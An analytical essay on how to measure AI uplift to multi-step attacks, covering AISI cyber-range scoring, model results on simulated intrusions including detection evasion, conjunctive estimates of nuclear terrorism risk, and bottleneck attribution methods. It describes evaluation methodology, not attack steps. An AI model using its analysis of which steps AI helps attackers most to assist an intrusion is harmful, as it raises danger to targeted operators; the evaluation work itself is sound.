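The main argument for partial scores is that they show progress before any model completes the whole chain. On The Last Ones, pass-or-fail scoring would have recorded only zeros until April 2026 and then a sudden 3 out of 10. Step counts had already shown that Opus 4.6 could get halfway, with an average of 16 of the 32 steps. This was a useful warning, but AISI could not have used it to predict how soon a model would complete all 32, because the remaining steps might have included an obstacle that no model would pass for years.

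### What the step counts leave out

AISI gives the model initial access to the network in both ranges, so even a perfect score covers only part of an intrusion. In the example chain, funding, procurement and entry into the network would all come before the first step of either range. Under the definitions used here, The Last Ones falls entirely within one stage and contains no handoff between stages.

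Neither range had active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Evaluators who give partial credit assume that an attacker keeps what it has gained, but a defender who notices an intruder at step 10 can shut it out, making the first ten steps of little use. Evaluators could allow for this by recording the first action that would have raised an alarm and separately scoring the steps completed before it.

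Equal credit is a bigger problem when a range crosses from one kind of work to another. Suppose a test has 20 milestones and one of them is getting from the office network to the industrial controls. That milestone is worth 5% of the score, the same as finding one more computer on the office network. An attempt that completes 12 office milestones and never reaches the controls would score 60%, although it cannot affect the physical process.

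An overall result can be misleading. The early Mythos Preview checkpoint, for example, failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI therefore cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The failure was weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment and about how well it could have used its IT access to attack that equipment.

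Scores on separate tasks can err in the other direction. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on individual tasks and on scenarios that require a whole attack, including recovery from failures along the way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at the individual network-attack tasks but had an average success rate of 59% on the scenarios. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% on the tasks and 27% on the scenarios. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had done so well on the individual tasks, the newer model could improve by only six points on them, but it improved by 32 points on the scenarios.

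The two sets contain different tasks, so the connections between steps may not explain the gap between 100% and 59%. Both models also succeeded in only about half of their attempts at evading detection. If the scenarios require evasion, weakness at that skill could account for much of the gap. Irregular would have to run the same tasks both separately and in sequence to tell which explanation is right.

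### Zero Energy

AISI has since built harder ranges, the hardest so far being Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader on The Last Ones in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's total as 12 out of 12. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median time as 15.4 hours, so five hours can't have been typical.

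Zero Energy's defenses are stronger than those of the earlier ranges but still incomplete. Its machines ran automated protection, but it had no security team, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and Zero Energy has only part of that. For the test, AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The results therefore show that the models could beat fixed defenses, but not that they could succeed against defenders who respond during the attack.

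Pass-or-fail scoring is also uninformative when every attempt succeeds. Both Astra models have perfect records, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, while GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution. Time and cost are useful measures for such models because an attacker can repeat a cheaper attack more often. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of zero doesn't show whether it almost succeeded or hardly got started.

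Scoring the failed runs by milestones would be harder than on The Last Ones, because AISI planted no route through Zero Energy and so had no solution to divide into steps. AISI still expected attackers to compromise the company's externally accessible machines first, but a mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without doing so, Zorz reports. If "compromise an external machine" had been the first milestone, a run that achieved the final objective could have scored zero under a rule that counted only consecutive milestones from the start. Real networks also contain mistakes, so a scoring rule should be able to credit an attacker who finds one.

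### Milestones on both sides of a handoff

Evaluators could avoid several of these problems by placing an exit milestone just before each handoff and an entry milestone just after it. An attempt would reach the exit milestone when the earlier stage has produced its output, and the entry milestone when the later stage has done something that requires that output. Receiving a file would not be enough, because a group can receive a file it doesn't understand. For the last handoff in the example chain, the exit milestone might be a lasting foothold in the operator's network, and the entry milestone might be a correct reading taken from the machinery through that foothold.

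Suppose a group makes 40 attempts with a model's help, of which 24 reach the exit milestone and 6 go on to reach the entry milestone. The handoff success rate is 6 of 24, or 25%. With a newer model, 32 of 40 attempts reach the exit milestone but still only 6 reach the entry milestone, so the handoff success rate falls to 19%. The average number of milestones reached still rises, because more attempts reach the exit milestone. An evaluator who looked only at that average would miss that all the improvement came before the handoff.

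The same record would resolve part of the difficulty with the Monterrey case. The attacker reached the exit milestone (a foothold in the office network) but not the entry milestone (any use of the industrial systems), whether an evaluator assigns the failed login to the intrusion or to the handoff.

Attackers can also take any route between paired milestones, because the milestones specify only what must be true at each boundary. For example, a group can reach the exit milestone by breaking into a network or by buying access from a broker. If attackers skip a handoff because an operator has connected its controllers directly to the internet, evaluators should record the handoff as unnecessary. They shouldn't mark it as passed, because the model didn't help with it, and marking it as failed would penalize the attackers for finding an easier path.

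Evaluators should also record the time of each milestone, so they can tell when an attempt failed only because stolen access had expired. Trials with human participants can use the same kind of record, and Active Site's laboratory trial tracked its participants' progress step by step.

The main weakness of this method is that it needs many attempts. Six successes in 24 are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 45%, and attempts that fail before the exit milestone provide no data about the handoff. If only two of 40 attempts reach that milestone, evaluators will need to run many more or start some from a reference input, a known-good substitute for the earlier stage's output.

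## Disputes over multiplied estimates of terrorist success

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb, so analysts have no completed attempts from which to estimate the odds. Some have instead made a conjunctive estimate, multiplying the probability of each step given success in the earlier ones. Two of the best-known results are less than one in a million per attempt and about one in 18. These analysts disagree about whether a long chain of steps makes a catastrophe improbable.

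### Mueller's 20 barriers

*Likelihood*, a chapter of political scientist John Mueller's book *Atomic Obsession*, lists 20 barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. They include finding poorly secured uranium, keeping conspirators loyal, building the device unnoticed and getting it to the target. Mueller complains that other writers show only that overcoming each barrier is "not impossible", although overcoming a whole series of them may be close to impossible.

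He then gives the group a 50% chance at each barrier, which he considers generous. The chance of clearing all 20 is one in 2^20, or one in 1,048,576. At one-third per barrier, it is one in 3^20, or one in 3,486,784,401. Both figures are correct, as is his estimate that 100 attempts at the 50% rate would have about a one in 10,500 chance of at least one success.

Lowering the initial guess from one-half to one-third makes the result about 3,300 times smaller, and Mueller chooses between them by judgment. He calls the exercise tentative, perhaps only illustrative, and thinks the list of obstacles is persuasive without any numbers. He also concedes that the barriers are not strictly independent. For example, a group that recruits for loyalty over competence is harder to detect but less likely to build a working bomb. He argues that even raising the lower figure a thousandfold to correct for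 this would leave odds of one in 3.5 million.

### Bunn's model

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, uses far fewer steps. A group chooses one of four ways to get a weapon or nuclear material, and if it succeeds it must produce a working bomb and then deliver it. Bunn's example uses these values:

| Route | Chance of choosing it | Chance that it works | Product |
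|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance of acquisition. Bunn multiplies this by 40% for a working bomb and 70% for delivery and detonation, which gives 5.6% per attempt. If two capable groups each have a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year, the risk is about 3.4% a year and 29% over a decade.

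Bunn offers these values as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. Halving the success rates for acquisition and for making a working bomb reduces the ten-year figure to 8%. Mueller calls the values "wildly favorable to the terrorists". He calculates that they imply a nearly 90% chance of success at each barrier to building the bomb, and more than 90% at each barrier to delivering it. Raising the chance of success at each of the 20 barriers from 50% to about 87% raises the overall chance from one in a million to Bunn's 5.6%, or one in 18.

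No such attack took place in the ten years after Bunn's article, but this does little to settle the dispute, because his own estimate implied a 71% chance of no attack. Bunn and Roth (2017) later called terrorist use of a nuclear bomb a "low-probability event", which could mean 8% or one in a million. Bunn could have overestimated the probability by a large factor and still justify spending on prevention, because he values the damage from an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1% risk over a decade means an expected loss of $40 billion. Mueller argues that some risks are small enough to accept, which requires the probability to be tiny.

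### Levi on combined defenses

Levi (2009; first published 2007) argues for imperfect defenses in *On Nuclear Terrorism* by multiplying the chances of success at each step of a plot. A ten-step plot with a 90% chance of success at each step succeeds about 35% of the time. If defenders double the chance of failure at each step, from 10% to 20%, the plot succeeds only 11% of the time. A measure that looks weak on its own can therefore be worth having. The saying that terrorists need to succeed only once applies across many plots, but within any one plot they must succeed at every step.

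Levi also considers how steps affect one another. If the group halved its chance of failure at every step, its overall chance of success would rise from 35% to 60%. But it would gain nothing if each of those changes doubled the chance of failure somewhere else. For example, hiring more scientists makes the bomb easier to build but gives the police more people to notice. An analyst who assumes the best staff at one step and the best secrecy at another may be combining advantages that no single group could have.

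The benefit also depends on defenders noticing mistakes. Levi describes a 1995 plot against airliners that failed after the plotters started a fire while preparing explosives. The September 11 hijackers also made errors, such as behaving conspicuously at flight schools, but nobody exploited them in time. Levi thinks nuclear terrorism is too complex and too poorly understood for numerical models of the whole system, and he prefers to study how defenses interact. His percentages are illustrations, so they don't support either Mueller's estimate or Bunn's.

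### Attackers who choose and adapt

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk from 28 biological agents with an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability on each branch. Some of the branches were decisions by terrorists, and experts supplied the probabilities. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It objected that terrorists observe defenses and pursue goals, so the probability that they will choose a given action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee also rejected the way the department modeled repeated attacks, because all the assumptions would change after a first attack. It advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it.

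Event trees came from the study of engineering failures and natural hazards, where no adversary is trying to beat the defenses. A chapter of the National Academies' review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, proposes three alternatives. The first is a decision tree in which the attacker takes whichever branch is expected to cause the most damage. The second is an optimization model in which defenders invest, attackers see the investments and choose a target, and defenders then limit the harm with what they have. The third is a game-theoretic model of both sides.

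Bunn's 20% for acquisition is an average over four routes, weighted by fixed chances of choosing each. A group that always picked the most promising route, theft with insiders, would have an overall success rate of 8.4% instead of 5.6%. If defenders then halved the success rate of insider theft, a group that kept using that route would succeed 4.2% of the time. But it could switch to outsider theft or the black market and succeed 5.6% of the time, so the defense would achieve less than it seemed to. Bunn does say in his article that terrorists will presumably choose the method they think most likely to work, and that they may respond to better security by improving their own capabilities. In later slides, he points out that earthquakes don't seek out the site least able to withstand them. He still considers probability estimates useful for organizing thought and finding weak points.

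DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review that its probabilities already reflected intelligent behavior. Intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and how they make decisions before giving their judgments, and a committee member had himself raised this possibility at a meeting in 2007. The department also criticized the alternatives for assuming that terrorists know which early choices will eventually do the most harm, when even the US government, after years of modeling, can't always predict this. It argued that a realistic model would need data on the consequences terrorists expect, which nobody has. The department said that experts it had consulted regarded the use of event trees for terrorism as at worst a matter of scientific debate.

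The department's first point has some force, since an analyst can account for the attacker's strategy when estimating a probability. But that estimate reflects the attacker's response to the defenses in place at the time. To compare a new defense with the old one, analysts have to make new estimates for each option. Otherwise, the model will assume that attackers ignore the change. The objection to all-knowing attackers is also fair. In Bunn's example, a group that wrongly believed a state would help it would succeed in only 1.4% of attempts. A model with a perfectly informed attacker is therefore better read as a worst case than as a forecast, and the committee described its optimization model as very conservative.

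### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

Mueller and Bunn both give every group the same chance of success at a given step. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, let that chance vary with an actor's power. They ask whether the greater danger of biological misuse comes from many actors with few resources or a few actors with many.

In their model an actor must pass N independent steps. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve: it is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply as power increases and then levels off. The number of actors follows a power law, so weak ones greatly outnumber strong ones. When the steps are equally difficult, an actor of power x who passes each with probability p(x) completes the chain with probability p(x)^N. If n(x) actors have that power and each tries once, the expected number of successes among them is:

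n(x) × p(x)^N

To illustrate the effect of the exponent, suppose 10,000 weak actors pass each step 20% of the time and ten strong actors pass each step 90% of the time.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.5 |

With ten steps, almost any success would come from a strong actor, while with four it would more likely come from a weak one. Sandberg and Nelson similarly conclude that the likely perpetrator of a biological event is a powerful actor, but that weaker actors can quickly become the likelier perpetrators as the number of steps falls. A technology that removes steps may therefore change who is dangerous as well as how often attacks succeed.

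The result depends on the steps being roughly equal in difficulty. According to Montague (2023), a later paper on biological risk, Sandberg and Nelson noted that a single step much harder than the rest might overturn their conclusion about which actors matter most. In the invented case, if only one in 10,000 weak actors could complete one of the two steps in the shortest chain, the weak actors' expected successes would fall from 400 to 0.2, below the strong actors' 8.1.

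Differences between actors also weaken Mueller's calculation. Suppose one group in 100 has a 90% chance at each of his barriers and the others have just under 50%, for an average of 50%. A randomly chosen group would then clear all 20 barriers about once in 820 attempts, over a thousand times more often than Mueller's figure, and nearly all the successes would come from the capable 1%. Even at his 50% rate, Mueller's thousandfold allowance for linked barriers would be too small.

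### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Multiplying six stages at 50% each gives about that figure. Trump won the nomination, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, used the article as his main example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He identified three problems that can make an estimate too low when it is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of stages.

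The most important error, according to a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), is failing to use conditional probabilities. A forecaster estimating the chance of success at a late stage has to assume that every earlier stage succeeded. Someone who doubted Trump in August should have revised their view of him, and of Republican voters, after imagining him winning through March. The same applies to the mixed population of terrorist groups above. About 80% of the groups that cleared ten barriers would be capable ones, so the average chance of clearing the eleventh would be 82%, even though the average for all groups is 50%.

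The second problem Yudkowsky identifies is that forecasters overlook other ways to reach the goal, which may make a listed stage unnecessary. Mueller does consider two other routes, stealing a finished bomb and being given one by a state, but judges both less likely than the one he analyzes.

The third is a reluctance to give high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75% in late March 2016. That required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention if he did. People who have learned to distrust their own confidence may hesitate to give numbers that high. Over a long list, this caution produces a large error. If ten steps each have a true chance of 95%, the chance of completing all ten is 60%, but a forecaster who lowers each estimate to 80% will report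 11%.

Multiplication is still valid if every stage is necessary and each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages. The product is then the chance that the whole plot succeeds, however small it is. Mueller has a good case that a nuclear plot involves a long chain of stages. The September 11 plot, he argues, needed a small group, little money and modest technical skill, and its members never had to trust criminals or strangers. A nuclear plot would need many more people who were both skilled and loyal, for months or years. Calling Mueller's estimate an instance of the fallacy doesn't answer that argument. A critic has to show which barrier is unnecessary, or which probability is too low once the group has got that far.

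Multiplication can also mislead in the other direction. According to a 2018 retrospective from NDU Press, a 10% annual chance of nuclear terrorism makes an attack almost certain over 50 years. But if the 10% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a true annual rate of 20% and a rate of zero, the chance of an attack in 50 years is about 50%, because there is an even chance that the true rate is zero.

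### Checking an estimate

A useful check is to divide a step into parts and see whether the total probability changes. Mueller says his fifth barrier could as easily be three. Counting it as three barriers at 50% each, instead of one at 50%, would cut the plot's estimated probability to a quarter, although the task would be the same. In a sound estimate, the probabilities of the parts multiply to the probability of the original step.

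A multiplied estimate also depends on whether a failure ends the attempt. If a group could try three times at every barrier, with a 50% chance each time, it would clear each one 87.5% of the time and all 20 about 7% of the time. Allowing three tries would be too generous for many of Mueller's barriers, since a group caught stealing uranium is unlikely to get a second chance. It may be reasonable for others, such as finding a seller, so each step needs its own assumption about retries.

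Where records exist, one estimate based on them can replace several guesses. Levi cites US drug enforcement estimates that cocaine leaving South America for the United States has a 35% to 70% chance of arriving, and Potter repeats them in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*. Multiplying three smuggling steps at 50% each would give 12.5%. A nuclear device may well be harder to move than cocaine, but an analyst who uses the lower figure should be able to explain the difference.

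The method can also be tested on past plots. If it gives a one-in-a-million chance to several attacks that happened, its probabilities are too low. A fair test has to include plots that failed, because any method that gives low probabilities would look wrong if tested only on famous successes.

An analyst can also work backward from the conclusion. Mueller writes that the chances of success are nothing like one in a thousand. With 20 barriers, the chance per attempt reaches one in a thousand when the typical chance of clearing each barrier is about 71%. Someone who accepts the list of barriers can look for evidence on whether groups that reach a barrier usually do better or worse than that. The 71% figure is easier to argue about than one in a million.

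## Finding the bottleneck in a chain

Multiplying the steps' success probabilities estimates the odds of a whole attack succeeding, but evaluators who can run only a few tests also need to know which step to examine. They usually look for the bottleneck. Analysts use that word in at least four ways, and each meaning can point to a different step in the same chain.

### Four meanings of bottleneck

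A bottleneck can be:

- the step that is least likely to succeed;
- the step that costs the attacker the most time or money;
- the step where AI adds most to the attacker's chances;
- the step whose removal would open the chain to attackers who can't complete it now.

Suppose the group in the example chain, working without AI, has a 60% chance of raising the money, 50% of buying the equipment, 40% of getting into the network and 30% of changing the physical process. Its chances at the three handoffs are 70%, 50% and 20%. Each figure assumes the group has succeeded at everything before that point, so its chance of completing the whole chain is the product of all seven, 0.25%, or about one in 400.

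Doubling any one of these figures doubles the product. Raising the last handoff from 20% to 40% gives 0.5%, and so does raising the intrusion from 40% to 80%. The least likely step matters because it has the most room to rise. The last handoff could rise fivefold before reaching 100%, while the first, at 70%, could rise only 1.4-fold. An equal gain in percentage points also has a larger effect at an unlikely step. Adding ten points to the last handoff raises the chance of completing the chain by half, and adding ten points to the first raises it by a seventh.

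A chain's total cost is the sum of its steps' costs, but its chance of success is the product of their success probabilities. A step that takes 3% of the group's budget can therefore be where most attempts fail, even though a model that did it for free would save only 3%.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests that companies identify bottlenecks in cyber operations where a model could give attackers meaningful uplift. These are not necessarily the steps least likely to succeed. If AI raises the chance of success at one step from 40% to 80% and leaves another at 10%, it has helped only with the easier step.

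The step that keeps new attackers out depends on who they are. A group that includes a plant engineer may find the physical stage fairly easy, while a group without one may be unable to complete it. A model that supplied the engineer's knowledge would add little to the first group's success, but it would make the second group a viable attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues apply this argument to network attacks, saying that stages such as finding an unknown vulnerability, which can take an expert months, have limited complex attacks to well-resourced actors.

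### Costly phases in Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues choose what to test by looking for costly phases. In the first of their framework's four parts, they collected typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's own incident data. They chose seven types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic between two parties, SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input), zero-day attacks and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a trusted web page). They therefore judged AI's likely contribution before they had estimated any costs.

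The second part is the bottleneck analysis. The team listed candidates from incident records, then surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 damaging attacks since 2010. The experts estimated the working days and direct expenses each phase would require if a Google security professional of median skill repeated the attack without AI. The team converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. The paper's appendix defines a bottleneck as any phase that needs at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

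| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The 10% threshold is lenient. With seven phases, an even split would give each about 14%, and all seven would count as bottlenecks. The 13 attacks had 34 bottlenecks, an average of 2.6 each. The result also depends on how analysts divide the attack, because a phase with a large share would contain no bottleneck if it were split into enough parts. With so few cases, a single attack can also shift an average. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11%.

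A more basic limit is that the survey can't show how often attackers fail at a phase, or which phases a novice could never complete. It measured only the effort of a competent professional repeating an attack that had already worked.

In the third part, evaluators design tests for the costly phases. They measure how much time a model saves, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. The fourth part combines the results into a "cost differential score" for the model. The published results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are mainly success rates. It solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only 1 of the 12 hard ones. That total is now only of historical interest, but the breakdown by skill shows why the cost shares are useful. The model did best at operational security (staying hidden), with a 40% success rate, and it reached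 30% at malware development.

Suppose, very roughly, that these rates were also the share of the work the model saved. Operational security belongs mainly to installation and command and control, which together make up less than 10% of the cost, so saving 40% there would cut the total by about 4%. Malware development belongs mainly to weaponization, where saving 30% would cut the total by about 11%. By this criterion, malware development matters more, despite its lower score.

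### Dividing the credit among steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) looks for the steps where AI helps attackers most. The SaferAI-led team built nine models of cyberattacks and estimated the chance of success at each step with and without AI. They then had to divide the total gain among the steps, which is awkward when the chances of success multiply.

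For example, AI might raise one step's success rate from 20% to 50% and another's from 40% to 60%. The product of the two rates then rises from 8% to 30%. If we add AI to the 40% step first, the product rises from 8% to 12%, so that step contributes four percentage points. If we add AI to that step second, the product rises from 20% to 30%, so it contributes ten.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, settles this by averaging a step's contribution over every order in which the improvements could arrive. Murray and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the product. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so improving a step adds the same amount whichever steps have already improved. There is then nothing to average. If the chance of success at step *i* is B(i) without AI and U(i) with it, the step's credit is:

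log U(i) − log B(i) = log [U(i) / B(i)]

The credit for a step therefore depends only on the factor by which it improved. In the example, the first step's chance rose by a factor of 2.5 and the second's by 1.5, so the first accounts for 69% of the logarithmic gain, whichever improvement is counted first.

Murray and colleagues express each credit as a percentage of the sum of all credits, ignoring minus signs in that sum. If AI doubled the chance of success at one step and halved it at another, the steps would get +50% and −50%, although the attack's overall chance hadn't changed. The percentages also don't show the size of the total gain, since a model that barely helps can have the same breakdown as one that raises the attack's chance of success twentyfold. The formula fails if an attacker had no chance at a step without AI, because it would divide by zero. Steps that keep new attackers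 out are often like this, so analysts need to look for them separately.

### Which tactics led

Five of the 14 ATT&CK tactics had the most influence: execution (running malicious code), impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation. The report's summary names only the first three. The nine attacks showed no consistent pattern. Initial access was among the most important tactics in many attacks with the AI capabilities of late 2025, but in others it had a negative value, which would mean AI made attackers worse at getting in.

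That is possible, since an AI tool can mislead its user or slow them down. But the negative values may also come from how the team made its estimates. Human experts assessed one of the nine attacks, and the team had a language model simulate experts for the other eight. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates. Suppose the baseline for a step was most likely 30% but might be much higher, so that its average was 36%. A simulated expert who thought AI helped slightly might answer 32%, give or take a little. The most likely value would rise but the average would fall, and because the attribution uses averages, the step would get a negative value.

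On the attack that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. An error of that size could make a true gain of 5% look like a loss, so the large positive values are more trustworthy than the small negative ones. Murray and colleagues describe all the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

A tactic that isn't part of an attack receives a value of 0%, the same as a tactic that AI doesn't help with. Lateral movement, for example, receives 0% in the phishing model because that model doesn't include it. A tactic could therefore look unimportant across the nine attacks only because few of them include it.

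### The example chain with AI

Now suppose AI raises the group's chances at each of the four stages by half, and raises its chances at the three handoffs to 80%, 70% and 50%.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Factor | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 13% |
| Handoff: money to purchase | 70% | 80% | 1.14 | 4% |
| Procurement | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 13% |
| Handoff: equipment to intrusion | 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 11% |
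| Network intrusion | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 13% |
| Handoff: access to physical process | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30% |
| Physical effect | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 13% |
| Whole chain | 0.25% | 5.1% | 20 | 100% |

The last handoff accounts for about 30% of the gain, more than twice as much as any stage, and the three handoffs together account for 46%. The chance of success rises by 30 percentage points at both funding and the last handoff. The last handoff accounts for more of the gain because its chance rises from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5, while funding's rises from 60% to 90%, a factor of only 1.5.

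The last handoff is also the step least likely to succeed without AI. It may not be the most expensive, since buying the equipment could easily cost more than all three handoffs. For a group with no engineer, the physical stage would be the obstacle, even though its share in the table is only 13%.

### How the bottleneck moves

AI moves the bottleneck, the step least likely to succeed, from the last handoff to the physical effect. Both steps become more likely to succeed, but the handoff's chance rises more, reaching 50% compared with 45% for the physical effect.

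The same can happen with costs. If AI halved the cost of weaponization in Google DeepMind's survey, reconnaissance would become the most expensive phase on average. Exploitation and delivery would rise from just under 10% of the total to just over 10%, although neither had become harder. A list of bottlenecks from attacks without AI therefore needs updating once attackers have AI. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to revise their attack types and bottlenecks as attackers adapt.

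Economists have studied this kind of dependence for decades. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, where a fault in one part among thousands destroyed the whole. In the model, a worker's skill *q* is the share of a product's value expected to survive that worker's task. Expected output from *n* tasks is:

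E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here *k* is capital, α determines how much it contributes, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. Because the skills multiply, having a better worker on one task makes it more valuable to have better workers on the others. In the example chain, raising the physical stage's chance of success by ten percentage points adds 0.08 points to the chance of completing the chain if the group has no other help. If AI has already improved the other six steps, the same increase adds 1.1 points, over 13 times as much. So a model that helps with only one step adds most, in percentage points, for attackers who are already good at the rest.

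Kremer also considers production in sequence, where a late mistake wastes more because it destroys the work already done. Suppose an attack has two steps that cost $10,000 each, one with a 20% chance of success and the other with 70%. If the 20% step comes first, most failed attempts end before the second payment, and the average cost per success is about $86,000. If it comes last, the average cost per success is about $121,000, though the attack's overall chance of success is 14% either way. An attacker would therefore pay more for help with a late step than for the same improvement at an early one.

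Kremer assumes that a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several unskilled ones. That assumption doesn't fit attacks in which a group can easily retry a step.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also models a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can spend longer on strategy. An attacker who leaves the fundraising to AI could likewise spend longer studying the machinery, and the group's success at the physical stage would rise even though the AI did nothing there. Attribution based on success rates would credit the AI's help to the physical stage, while a test that offered AI only at that stage would miss that effect.

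Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, explain why gains can also arrive suddenly. In their model, a person has to check the output of an AI that does a single step, but if the AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last result. Suppose each check takes an hour and the person repeats the request until the result is right. A person can do the first of two steps by hand in an hour, and the AI succeeds at the second 90% of the time. Giving the AI the first step as a separate job would save no time, since checking it takes an hour. But if the AI does both steps together, each attempt needs only one check, and this is faster overall once the AI succeeds at the first step more than 53% of the time. Raising its success rate on that step from 30% to 50% would therefore not change who does the step, but raising it from 50% to 60% would. In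 data on ordinary occupations, Demirer and colleagues found that AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighboring ones.

A handoff in an attack may behave the same way. Successive models could get better at it with no visible effect until one became reliable enough to complete it without anyone checking the work. Tests in which an evaluator inspects the output of every step would not show that change.

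However, relieving one step doesn't always overload the next. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, in which some firms had access to a frontier AI model for finding software vulnerabilities. Those firms disclosed more vulnerabilities, but the study detected no slowdown in fixing them. Perhaps the people making the repairs had time to spare, or AI helped them too. The finding concerns defenders, but an attacker's next step could also have spare capacity.

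### When handoffs are not on the list

All of these methods compare only the steps that an analyst has written down. The seven phases that Rodriguez and colleagues use all belong to network intrusion, and their version of the chain has spread to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which adapts its diagram of a cyberattack from their paper. But two of the 13 attacks in Rodriguez and colleagues' survey, Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, reached physical equipment. The list has no separate phase for turning network access into control of that equipment, so the experts had to count that work under one of the seven phases or leave it out.

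Results from the same line of testing suggest that testing phases one at a time misses something. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, each of which tests a single bottleneck task. It solved none of 13 new challenges that required several phases in a row, in at least ten attempts at each. The new challenges were also meant to be harder and more realistic, so the connections between phases may explain only part of the difference. In AISI's tests, later models have completed whole simulated intrusions.

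In the example chain, an analyst who multiplied only the four stages would get 3.6% without AI and 18% with it. Both figures are too high, and they imply a fivefold uplift when the true uplift is twentyfold. The analyst would give each stage 25% of the credit and miss the step where AI helped most.

A more careful analyst might ask the experts for the chance of each stage given the actual output of the one before. The total would then be right, but the analyst could still credit the wrong part of the chain. If the experts counted the last handoff as part of the physical stage, that stage would rise from 6% to 22.5% and receive 44% of the credit. If they counted it as part of the intrusion, the intrusion would receive 44%. The first result would lead evaluators to test the model's knowledge of machinery and the second its hacking, although the handoff improved most.

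## Comparison with no-AI groups in planning exercises

The success rates in the example chain are invented, and most of those in SaferAI's nine attack models came from a language model simulating experts. Evaluators can get more reliable numbers by comparing two groups on the same task, one with AI and one without. They can't run that experiment on a real attack, so several have asked people to write attack plans and had experts grade them. A plan can cover every stage of a chain and takes few resources to produce, and a mismatch between two stages may be visible on paper. The main published trials concern biological and chemical weapons.

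### What a no-AI arm holds equal

A no-AI group is used to estimate how the same attackers would have done without the model, which nobody can observe directly. The estimate is valid only if the two groups differ in no other way that affects performance. Random allocation balances differences between people on average, but with only a handful of teams, the stronger ones can still end up in one group by chance. Evaluators have to equalize working conditions themselves, because random allocation does not.

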